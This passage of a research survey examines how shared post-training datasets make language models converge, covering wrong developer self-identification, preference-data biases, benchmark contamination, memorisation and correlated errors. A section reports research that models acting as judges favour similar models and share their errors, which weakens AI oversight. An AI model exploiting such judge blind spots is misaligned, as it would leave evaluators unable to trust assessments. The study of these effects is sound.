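*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collects early cases of models misidentifying themselves or their developers. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to an OpenAI developer page. ByteDance's Seed called itself GPT. Google's Gemini-Pro identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese.

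*Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models, or 26.8%, named the wrong developer. Five claimed to be from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, with some models making more than one claim. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial prompts and found that models that named another company mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These rates depend on how hard the questioner pushes. Because *Just Ask* tested only 41 models, its 26.8% could easily have been ten points higher or lower.

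*Just Ask* infers from how often models name OpenAI as their developer that text from OpenAI's models dominates tuning data. That's plausible, but a base model could also have picked up the name in pretraining, because the web has been full of ChatGPT transcripts since 2023. A model can also inherit a developer's name through parameters taken from another model. One of the four developers whose models claimed to be from DeepSeek is TNG Tech, which is known for merging DeepSeek's models.

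A developer can try to correct the mistake with a few examples of the right answer. The Tülu 3 mixture includes such examples, in the form of hand-written answers about the model itself, but *Just Ask* still lists the mixture's maker, the Allen Institute for AI, under both OpenAI and Anthropic in its results. A wrong name is easy to spot and causes little damage, but a wrong fact from the same teacher would be harder to trace because many sources could have supplied it.

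### Length, formatting and whose values count

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two biases that commonly distort preference data: longer answers look more helpful to judges, and a fluent wrong answer can beat a clumsy right one. A judge with the first bias tends to mark the longer response as chosen. DPO then makes long responses more likely in every model trained on the dataset.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of twelve SFT datasets shows how strong the preference can be. As the judge for AlpacaEval, GPT-4 gave the highest win rates to models trained on the three datasets with the longest responses (ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and OpenAssistant). The model trained on FLAN v2, whose responses average about 31 tokens, scored highest on a test of factual knowledge and lowest on AlpacaEval, at 3.2%. The datasets differ in more than length, and people often do want more than a few words.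 But across models, the win rate correlated closely with the number of unique tokens in a response, and Wang and colleagues warn that relying on such a judge can hide real differences in ability.

Presentation can also determine which response in a pair is preferred. In a public dataset of code preferences, Djuhera and colleagues found pairs in which both programs did the same thing and the chosen one differed only in having extra commentary. A model trained on these pairs learns to add comments, which not all programmers want. These cases don't show whether deeper biases of judgement come from tuning data. Testing that requires experiments that also vary the base model.

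A single chosen response also hides disagreement between people. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found conflicting preferences in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair. Individuals are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and compared the scores each person gave on similar prompts. For the typical participant, the scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these comparisons. People seem to agree more easily on which values a response expresses. In *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers labelled the human values in HH-RLHF responses and reached an agreement of 0.85, although they had trained together on a shared list of definitions.

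*Helpful or Safe?* used reward models to re-score 500 random UltraFeedback pairs that GPT-4 had labelled. Two general-purpose models agreed with the original labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a model trained only on safety agreed 45.2% of the time. The paper concludes that GPT-4's labels consistently favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety. But 45.2% is only just below chance, and many prompts in a general dataset raise no safety question, so the result is better evidence that the labels contain almost no information about safety. This matters to developers who expect UltraFeedback to make a model safer.

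### When all the candidates are alike

More annotators from more countries would help only if the responses they choose between differ in ways they care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes to a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, the dataset can't record a preference for a religious one, however carefully its developers recruit participants.

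Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four responses to each. The main analysis uses two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual autonomy ("self-expression"). For each prompt, two responses leaned towards opposite ends of a scale, a third was balanced, and the fourth was Llama 3.3's ordinary answer.

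People in every country varied widely on both scales. The researchers then gave the prompts to 21 leading models, open and commercial, and had GPT-4o place the responses on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models scored toward the secular and self-expressive ends. 59% of people scored below the lowest-scoring models on at least one scale, so their preferences fell outside the models' range. The researchers chose the prompts to bring out differences in values, so the gap would presumably be smaller for requests such as fixing a spreadsheet.

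Most preference datasets get their candidate responses by sampling several times from one model, or from several models independently. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such samples included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented response 30% of the time. Sampling more randomly didn't reliably help, and neither did using more models. PRISM drew its candidates from 21 models, but training on its original responses still didn't move models towards traditional or survival values.

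Their solution, which they call negatively correlated sampling, is to make the candidates depend on each other, so that one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. In practice, they need only a short prompt for one model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%. They don't name these values in the prompt, but they do ask for variety in values, which is what the test measures, so the training results are more persuasive. Training on candidates generated this way for PRISM made all four methods that the researchers tried, including SFT and DPO, substantially better at steering a model towards any of the four values.

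Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so a developer can see where opinions split and train for one group or another. This should widen the range of preferences a model can learn. But if developers all trained on the whole dataset in the same way, their models could still end up with the same new balance of values.

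## Benchmark audits: shared test questions and converging scores

Developers who reuse a dataset may also inherit questions from the benchmarks they later use to test their models. Such leaks raise scores and add to the impression that open models are converging. "Converging" can mean that scores bunch together, as when several models get about 90% on the same test, or that the models themselves grow alike because their developers chose data that raises the same scores.

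Models with similar scores aren't necessarily alike. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly may miss the same 20 questions, or each may miss 20 that the other gets right. Models can also learn the same habits from one dataset but score differently because one has a stronger base model.

### How Omni-MATH questions reached Caco

Omni-MATH is a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Li and colleagues searched for its questions in the datasets of their lineage graph, counting only exact matches. Of the 4,406 questions, they found 3,502 (79.48%) in DeepScaleR-Preview and 2,554 (57.97%) in Big-Math-RL-Verified. Both are collections of problems for reinforcement learning, and their developers had used Omni-MATH as a source.

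Caco-1.3M, a large reasoning dataset, contains 1,672 questions from Omni-MATH (37.95% of the benchmark), although it did not use Omni-MATH directly. The questions came through two of its sources, DeepScaleR-Preview and Big-Math-RL-Verified. A user who checked Caco's list of sources would find no benchmarks, because the overlap originates in the material from which those sources were built.

Li and colleagues found similar leaks from four other benchmarks. The table gives some of the largest.

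| Benchmark | Dataset | Questions found | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | Skywork-OR1 | 4,265 of 4,406 (96.8%) | Direct, and through DeepScaleR-Preview |
| Omni-MATH | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | 1,275 of 4,406 (28.9%) | Through Big-Math-RL-Verified |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepCoder-Preview | 89 of 101 (88.1%) | Direct |
| LiveCodeBench | AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | 45 of 101 (44.6%) | Through DeepCoder-Preview |
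| TheoremQA | OpenHermes 2.5 | 498 of 799 (62.3%) | Through Open-Platypus |
| SciBench | OpenHermes 2.5 | 456 of 690 (66.1%) | Through Open-Platypus |
| TruthfulQA | UltraFeedback | 811 of 817 (99.3%) | Direct |

LiveCodeBench's maintainers try to prevent this by continually adding new programming problems, so that a model can be tested on problems newer than its training data. This protection fails if a developer copies a recent version of the benchmark into a training set, as happened with version 5 and DeepCoder-Preview.

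UltraFeedback contains nearly all of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. This leak is different because a model tuned on UltraFeedback's preference pairs learns to favour the responses that GPT-4 rated highest, not the benchmark's own answers. Those responses include any that GPT-4 misjudged, so the leak could give many models the same wrong answers as well as higher scores.

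A path in the lineage graph shows only that questions could have passed along it. For example, one path runs from TheoremQA through OpenHermes 2.5 to DeepMath-103K, but Li and colleagues give no leak rate for DeepMath-103K. The graph can also omit routes. Every path it shows from Omni-MATH to Fast-Math-R1-SFT passes through Light-R1-SFTData, but they found 214 Omni-MATH questions in Fast-Math-R1-SFT and only 122 in Light-R1-SFTData. At least 92 must have arrived some other way, unless the search of Light-R1-SFTData missed questions because they were formatted differently.

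### What text matching finds and misses

Exact matching misses a question if a single comma differs. A common alternative is to compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used 13-grams to check Olmo 3, an open model family whose post-training data is public. They searched the training data for every run of 13 tokens in a test question, then calculated what share of the question's tokens fell within at least one matching run. If a training example contains the first 15 tokens of a 20-token question, for instance, the overlap is 75%.

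They compared four of Olmo 3's post-training datasets with 15 evaluation tasks. For nine tasks, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the average overlap was at most 2% in every dataset. The table shows the percentage overlap for the other six. "Think" is the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before it answers, and "Instruct" is the version that answers directly.

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
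|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 21.5 | 14.7 | 30.1 | 20.9 |
| WildBench (real users' requests) | 20.5 | 6.5 | 26.4 | 6.9 |
| MATH, geometry | 15.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 9.5 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| MATH, algebra | 10.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 7.6 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 7.2 |

An overlap of 30% could come from a few problems copied whole or from stock phrases that appear in many, so these figures don't measure the share of questions that leaked. Karouzos and colleagues trace the MATH overlap to OpenThoughts3. Its mathematics questions derive from OpenMathInstruct 2, which derives from MATH's training questions. Training and test questions in MATH are often worded alike, so some overlap would appear even if no test question had leaked.

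N-gram matching can also miss a leak completely. If someone replaces the middle token of a 25-token question, only two runs of 12 tokens remain, and the measured overlap falls from 100% to zero. Translating or rewording a question has the same effect, and developers often reword questions when they build synthetic data.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's training data contains many semantic duplicates, which ask the same thing as a test question in different words, despite its developers' filtering. When the researchers trained models on such duplicates, scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, rose by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a control benchmark stayed flat. A smaller, realistic number of duplicates also raised scores on questions from the same benchmark that had no duplicate in the training set.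 The models had improved at that particular test more than at reasoning in general. The gains were broader for programming, where duplicates of questions from one Python benchmark, MBPP, also raised scores on another, HumanEval.

Two models tuned on the same leaked questions should agree more often on those questions than on new ones. A study that measures similarity on a leaked benchmark may therefore overstate how similar the models are on other questions.

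### What 600 training runs show

*OpenDataArena* is the broadest comparison of how post-training datasets affect scores. Its team fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B) on one dataset at a time, with standardised settings. They used over 120 datasets in more than 600 training runs and tested the resulting models on 22 benchmarks.

Scores varied widely from dataset to dataset in mathematics and code, especially for Llama 3.1, but not in general tasks. The team compared only datasets that had reached the top 50 in a domain, so the full range must be wider. Newer mathematics datasets were much better. Qwen2.5 averaged about 35 in mathematics when fine-tuned on datasets from 2023 and about 56 when fine-tuned on those from the third quarter of 2025. Code datasets showed no such steady improvement.

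Training on the AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled dataset nearly closed the gap in average scores between two base models. The table shows their scores before and after training, with the earlier scores calculated from the reported gains.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, before | 16.0 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Mathematics, after | 74.5 | 77.4 | 2.9 |
| Code, before | 29.1 | 50.2 | 21.1 |
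| Code, after | 64.0 | 68.7 | 4.7 |

This is direct evidence that a shared dataset can make scores converge, although it doesn't show whether the two models now fail on the same questions. It is an extreme case, because AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled ranked first in mathematics for both models. Across all the datasets compared, Qwen3 kept the highest median score in every domain and Llama 3.1 generally had the lowest. LIMO, a very small mathematics dataset, lowered Llama 3.1's mathematics score.

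AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled also contains questions from Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench, two benchmarks in the test suite. If the mathematics average gives equal weight to its nine benchmarks, the Omni-MATH questions that Li and colleagues found can account for at most 3.2 points of Qwen2.5's 37.7-point gain. The code average covers only four benchmarks, so the LiveCodeBench questions could account for up to 11.1 points of its 18.5-point gain, which makes the code result much less certain than the mathematics result.

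The team also checked whether the datasets that work best for one model work best for another. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 rankings was 0.90 in mathematics, 0.35 in science, 0.28 in code and −0.32 in general tasks.

The team suggests that Qwen3 had already learned what the general datasets teach. The explanation may also be partly statistical, because small random differences can reorder the ranking when scores are close together. If a dataset could enter the comparison by reaching the top 50 with either model, datasets that did badly with both were left out, which lowers the correlation. Both models also come from Alibaba, and the paper reports no such correlation between Qwen and Llama.

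Still, the mathematics figure may explain why reuse is so concentrated in mathematics. If datasets rank the same way for several base models, the developers of those models all have a reason to pick the same data. Datasets have no such common ranking on general tasks, and the lineage graphs show less concentrated reuse in general chat.

Benchmarks may also lead developers to favour one type of response. A dataset's average response length had a correlation of 0.81 with the resulting score in mathematics, but −0.29 in code. OpenThoughts3, whose responses average more than 14,000 tokens, did very well. A developer who wants a high mathematics score therefore has good reason to choose long worked reasoning, whatever the base model. Length may not be the cause of the higher scores, since capable reasoning models tend to write the longest responses, but developers would still choose the same data.

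### GSM8K and MATH as source, target and test

GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH of competition problems. Each has a training set and a test set. Developers use the training sets to build new datasets, then judge those datasets by how well models trained on them score on the test sets.

MetaMathQA shows how this becomes a loop. Its developers rewrote training questions from GSM8K and MATH, and its good results on GSM8K then helped get it included in both SmolTalk and the Gamayun model's training data. Each new dataset built this way contains more variations on the same questions, and developers have a reason to include them because they raise benchmark scores. The loop extends beyond mathematics. In the *OpenDataArena* graph, the datasets that rank highest for general ability draw on GSM8K and MATH more often than on general sources such as Wikipedia.

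The usual rules allow models to train on a benchmark's training questions, but a high GSM8K score then partly reflects practice on questions of the same kind. A rise in scores across many models could mean that they all reason better or that they have all had the same practice.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to reduce this effect by giving every model some practice before testing it. The researchers trained each model on one question from the benchmark, then applied reinforcement learning on the rest before the final test. The models' rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of word problems, differed considerably without this practice but became much more similar with it. So some of the differences between models' ordinary scores reflect familiarity with a test, even when no questions have leaked.

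### Qwen models and questions seen before

In 2025, researchers noticed that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's mathematics scores even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little for Llama's scores. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Qwen had seen the questions before. They gave models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, and had them generate the rest.

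Given only part of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the questions and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any questions from LiveMathBench, which came out after both models. Guessing can't explain a rate above 50%, although it can produce some short endings. When given 80% of each question, Llama completed 3 of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME competition, which also came after both models.

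Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards, and even random rewards raised its MATH-500 score. Much of that rise came from the model adapting to the standard chat template, which had lowered its starting score. Training mostly brought the score back to its level without the template. The researchers attribute the remaining gain to recalled answers. When they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics, so this contrast is weaker evidence of memorisation than the completed questions.

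Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found the same pattern of completed questions in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B. After training with wrong rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned higher probability to the correct answers on MATH-500 but lower probability to the text as a whole, as expected if it were recalling answers. Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower its performance on leaked benchmarks by strengthening or weakening certain neurons. The model improved slightly on LiveMathBench, but on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, so the researchers think it had mainly learned to format its answers.

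Wu and colleagues believe that Qwen memorized the questions in pretraining, since web pages and code repositories contain benchmark problems with their solutions. If so, two developers who tune Qwen2.5 on unrelated datasets will still get models that have both memorized MATH-500, and the models' agreement on that test would come from the base model. Memorization may also affect comparisons of datasets, including the 0.90 correlation between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in mathematics, because both models may have been trained on some of the test questions.

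### How far scores have bunched together

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how closely the top five models score on each of 60 text benchmarks. If $s_1$ is the best score, $s_5$ the fifth best and $n$ the number of test questions, their saturation index is

$$S = \exp\Big(-\frac{(s_1 - s_5)^2}{E^2}\Big), \qquad E^2 = \frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

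$E$ is the uncertainty in the gap between the two scores. The index $S$ is 1 if the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to $E$. If the best and fifth-best models score 95% and 93% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions, $E$ is about 3.4 percentage points and $S$ is about 0.70, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

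That count depends heavily on the formula. The usual formula for sampling error divides by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. In the example, it would give an uncertainty of 0.34 points, and a gap of 2 points would clearly separate the models. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results. When they divided by $n$ instead, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation class. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

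Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though this trend alone was not statistically significant. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula itself gives them a smaller $E$.

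*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI (2026)* uses a simpler measure, the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time. Once all scores lie between 90% and 100%, the standard deviation can't exceed 5 percentage points, however much the models differ in other ways.

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares how well 41 open models identify what a user wants. On the SNIPS test, 32 of them scored above 80%. On Powerplay11, a harder test, the best score was 53.7%. The same models can therefore look nearly equal on one test and not on another. BLOOM-7B, which is older than Alpaca, scored 91.4% on SNIPS despite doing very badly overall, so a high SNIPS score doesn't require any of the shared chat datasets.

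By August 2026, leading models were scoring near the maximum on several older tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several had passed 90% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and scores on MATH-500 were similarly high. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer reported either score, though not necessarily for this reason. Overall ability has not converged to the same extent. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The average gap of 8 points on the index is similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

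Shared datasets are therefore only one possible reason for bunched scores. Models have also become more capable, and capable models all score near the maximum on an old test. Leaderboards include closed models with private training data, so public post-training datasets are unlikely to be the main reason scores bunch at the top. They are a more likely explanation in cases like AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, where training on one dataset brought two different base models to nearly the same score.

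Rising accuracy also makes models agree more, even if their errors remain independent. Two independent models that each answer 60% of questions correctly will both be right or both wrong on 52% of them. If each improves to 95%, that figure rises to 90.5%. Researchers comparing existing models have to allow for this before they treat agreement as a sign of shared data.

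## Comparisons of existing models: do they make the same mistakes?

Public leaderboards keep each model's answer to every question, so researchers can compare hundreds of models without training any. In these comparisons, models often choose the same wrong answers. It is harder to estimate how often independent models would do so, and harder still to link the agreement to tuning data, because few of the records list it.

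### Three measures

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions they both miss. With four options per question, two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones match a third of the time. The measure excludes questions that both models answer correctly, so rising accuracy doesn't inflate it directly. But it also ignores how often both models miss the same question.

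Error consistency uses all the questions but records only whether each answer is right. Suppose one model gets 80% of questions right, another gets 70%, and they are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions. Independent models with these accuracies would both be right on 56% (0.8 × 0.7) and both wrong on 6% (0.2 × 0.3), so the expected overlap is 62%. Error consistency is the excess over this figure, divided by the largest possible excess:

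$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.47$$

A score of 0 means that the models' errors overlap no more than independent errors would, and 1 means that the models miss exactly the same questions. In the example, both models are wrong on 15% of questions, two and a half times as many as if their errors were independent. The score is 0.47 whether they choose the same wrong option on all of those questions or on none.

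*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to count such differences. CAPA uses the same fraction but counts a match only when the two models give the same answer. With four options per question, independent models in the example would both be right on 56% of questions and happen to choose the same wrong option on 2%, so they would match on 58%. CAPA is 0.52 if the two models always choose the same wrong option when both fail, and 0.17 if they never do.

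CAPA also takes account of how sure each model is. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to option $o$, the observed agreement over $n$ questions is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{questions}}\;\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

and the expected agreement uses each model's average probability for the correct option in place of its accuracy. This makes CAPA sensitive to confidence. Suppose two models favour the same option on every question, each question has two options, and the models are right 70% of the time. If they give their favourite a probability of 60%, CAPA is only 0.03. If they give it 99%, CAPA is 0.95, although no answer has changed. A higher CAPA can therefore mean that models have become surer of answers they already shared.

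### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. They compared 349 open-weight models from Hugging Face's leaderboard on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models agreed 42.3% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 12.7%, since most of the questions have ten options. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 open and closed models and 14,042 four-option questions, agreement was 60%, against 33% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

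Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose 70% of wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option and 15% to each of the other two. When two models that err independently are both wrong, they will then choose the same option 53.5% of the time, not far below the HELM average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Every model may favor the same wrong option because the question is badly written, because people often make the same mistake, or because the models learned it from the same data.

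Two models can also give the same wrong answer because they share an answering bias, such as choosing the first option when unsure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions and counting how often the two models' answers still match. It compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and finds that they share some confident errors. The sample is small, and at least one comparison, based on 12 questions, isn't statistically significant. Shuffling also can't rule out that the models agree because a question is flawed, which the paper lists as a possible cause alongside shared pretraining and shared misconceptions.

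Some pairs of models on HELM make nearly identical mistakes. When Meta's Llama 3.2 90B vision model and Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which makes sense because Meta built one from the other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions and chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between these two models. The matching answers suggest a common origin but don't show whether the companies shared a model, a dataset or something else.

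### Which pairs agree most

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the agreement rate of a pair of models changes with each feature of the pair when the other features stay the same. The table gives the main results in percentage points. The last row combines three of the regression's coefficients.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement for an average pair with nothing in common | 39.8 | 60.2 |
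| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | Not recorded |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On HELM, accuracy matters about six times as much as coming from the same company for whether two models make the same mistakes. One possible reason, unrelated to training data, is errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, those questions make up an eighth of the errors of a model that scores 60%, but half the errors of one that scores 90%. Accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer to these questions, and the benchmark will count it as a shared mistake.

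The full regression for Hugging Face also includes each model's size, the difference in size, the model's generation, and whether it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. All its features together explain 34% of the variation between pairs. No variable in any of the regressions describes post-training data, so shared datasets could account for some of the remaining variation, but so could other omitted variables.

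The variables that the regression does include may also capture some of the effect of shared data. The "same company" variable counts individual developers as companies, and one person's models often share a tuning set. For example, the list has five versions of one developer's Homer model. Many other entries are modified copies of Qwen2.5 Instruct models, so they share Alibaba's private post-training data as well as its base model. If two developers adopt the same good dataset, both their models become more accurate, so holding accuracy constant can remove part of the dataset's effect.

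Models with the "same architecture" may also have different base models. The paper's model list gives the software class that runs each model, and Falcon3, DeepSeek's 67B model and a version of Yi appear under Llama's class, although different organisations pretrained them. Two models made from Microsoft's Phi-3 appear under Mistral's class. If the regression used these labels, it probably understates the effect of a shared base model.

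The results also depend on which models are compared. Kim and colleagues started with the 500 most accurate of 2,041 models, then kept all usable ones from major developers and at most five from each individual. The cap stops one prolific individual from dominating the results, but the accuracy cutoff leaves out weaker models. The reported margins of error are also too narrow, because the 60,726 pairs are far from independent. They are formed from 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs.

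### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also tested what shared errors would do in hiring, the setting where the theory of monoculture began. Twenty models from five companies rated how well 60 real résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of these résumé-job pairs by hand and treated any difference between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The average correlation between the errors of two models from different companies was about 0.65. Some of this correlation comes from errors in the human ratings. If a person rates a candidate too low, every model that rates the candidate correctly will appear too generous.

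In the first simulation, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When firms picked their models at random, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same quarter, and 75% would get none. Not all of these rejections are errors, since some applicants suit none of the jobs. A perfect ranking that every firm used would also exclude 75%.

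Using the newest model from each company excluded slightly more people than using random models. But in a second simulation, where each firm had one vacancy, the newest models gave firms the best hires because they were the most accurate. As Peng and Garg predicted, applicants who found work were more likely to get a firm they wanted when all firms shared one model. Sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked at random.

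### Likeness, capability and judging

Goel and colleagues divided 130 official developer models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with other developers' models in its group, so that similarity within a company's model family wouldn't inflate the result. CAPA rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and in most tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Error consistency and a version of CAPA that ignores confidence also rose, so the greater overlap by these measures doesn't arise only because more accurate models are more confident. A measure of the distance between the models' full probability distributions showed no clear trend.

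Similar models also give each other better marks. Goel and colleagues rewrote 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without the answer options and had nine models judge each other's answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). The average correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it judged was 0.84. Much of that was due to accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. Kim and colleagues found the same bias, which they explain by judges accepting wrong answers when they would have made the same mistake. A preference dataset labelled by one model could therefore reward that model's own errors.

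The most relevant evidence on tuning data is in an appendix to Goel and colleagues' paper. They compared base models with each other and instruction-tuned models with each other. Similarity rose faster with accuracy among the tuned models. The paper also reports CAPA for several pairs of small models before and after tuning. Falcon3 Mamba, from the makers of Falcon3, is not a transformer like the others.

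| Pair | Base versions | Instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 and Mistral v0.3 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral v0.3 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Every pair of models became more alike, and Falcon3 ended up closer to Llama and Mistral than to another model in its own family. Goel and colleagues suggest that the developers may have used similar instruction datasets. They didn't check this, and mostly couldn't have, because the companies haven't published the full data for these models.

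Another possible explanation is that tuning makes models more confident in their answers, which would raise CAPA even if they favoured the same options as before. The version of CAPA that ignores confidence would help test this, but the appendix reports it only for the general trend, not separately for base and tuned models. Recalculating the table with that version would take little effort, since the leaderboard data is public.

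### When hard questions explain the agreement

All three measures treat every question as equally hard, so they share a weakness of the homogenization measure $H$: hard questions can make independent models look alike. Jo and colleagues allow for this with item response theory, which designers of school exams use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. In its simplest form, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

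$$\Phi(a_i\,\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the question is, and $a_i$ is how strongly the question separates good models from bad ones. $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. If a model has ability 0.5 and $a = 1$ for every question, it has a 93% chance of answering an easy question with $d = 1$ correctly and a 31% chance on a hard one with $d = -1$.

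If two such models take a test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, they will both be right or both be wrong on about 72% of it, even if their successes are independent on every question. Each model gets 62% right overall, so the overlap expected from their accuracies is only 53%, and their error consistency is 0.41. The difference in difficulty alone produces a score almost as high as in the earlier example.

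Jo and colleagues fitted this statistical model to results from HELM and from 451 language models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result and measured how strongly the residuals correlated between language models. They also treated each answer option as a separate item, so the statistical model could account for wrong options that language models in general tend to choose. When it left out item difficulty, the correlations were strongly positive, as in the two earlier studies. When it included difficulty, most of the excess correlations shrank and some became slightly negative.

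Goel and colleagues had also sorted questions by difficulty, measured by how many models answered them correctly. They found similar CAPA scores in each group, with a slight rise for the hardest, and concluded that difficulty doesn't explain why better models are more alike. The two results can both be right, because one is about how similarity changes with accuracy and the other is about how much similarity there is to explain.

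Item response theory, however, has to estimate a question's difficulty from the answers of the same models being compared. If nearly all of them learned the same false claim from one dataset, nearly all will miss the question about it. The method will then classify the question as hard, and the results will not show the shared error.

Jo and colleagues show that this happens in practice. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, although these models presumably share much of their design and data. As they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look alike, because others could answer questions that they all missed. They repeated the test with classifiers that predicted income from census data. Forty random forests (collections of decision trees) seemed independent when analysed alone, and looked similar only after the researchers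 added other types of classifier and artificial models that answered at random.

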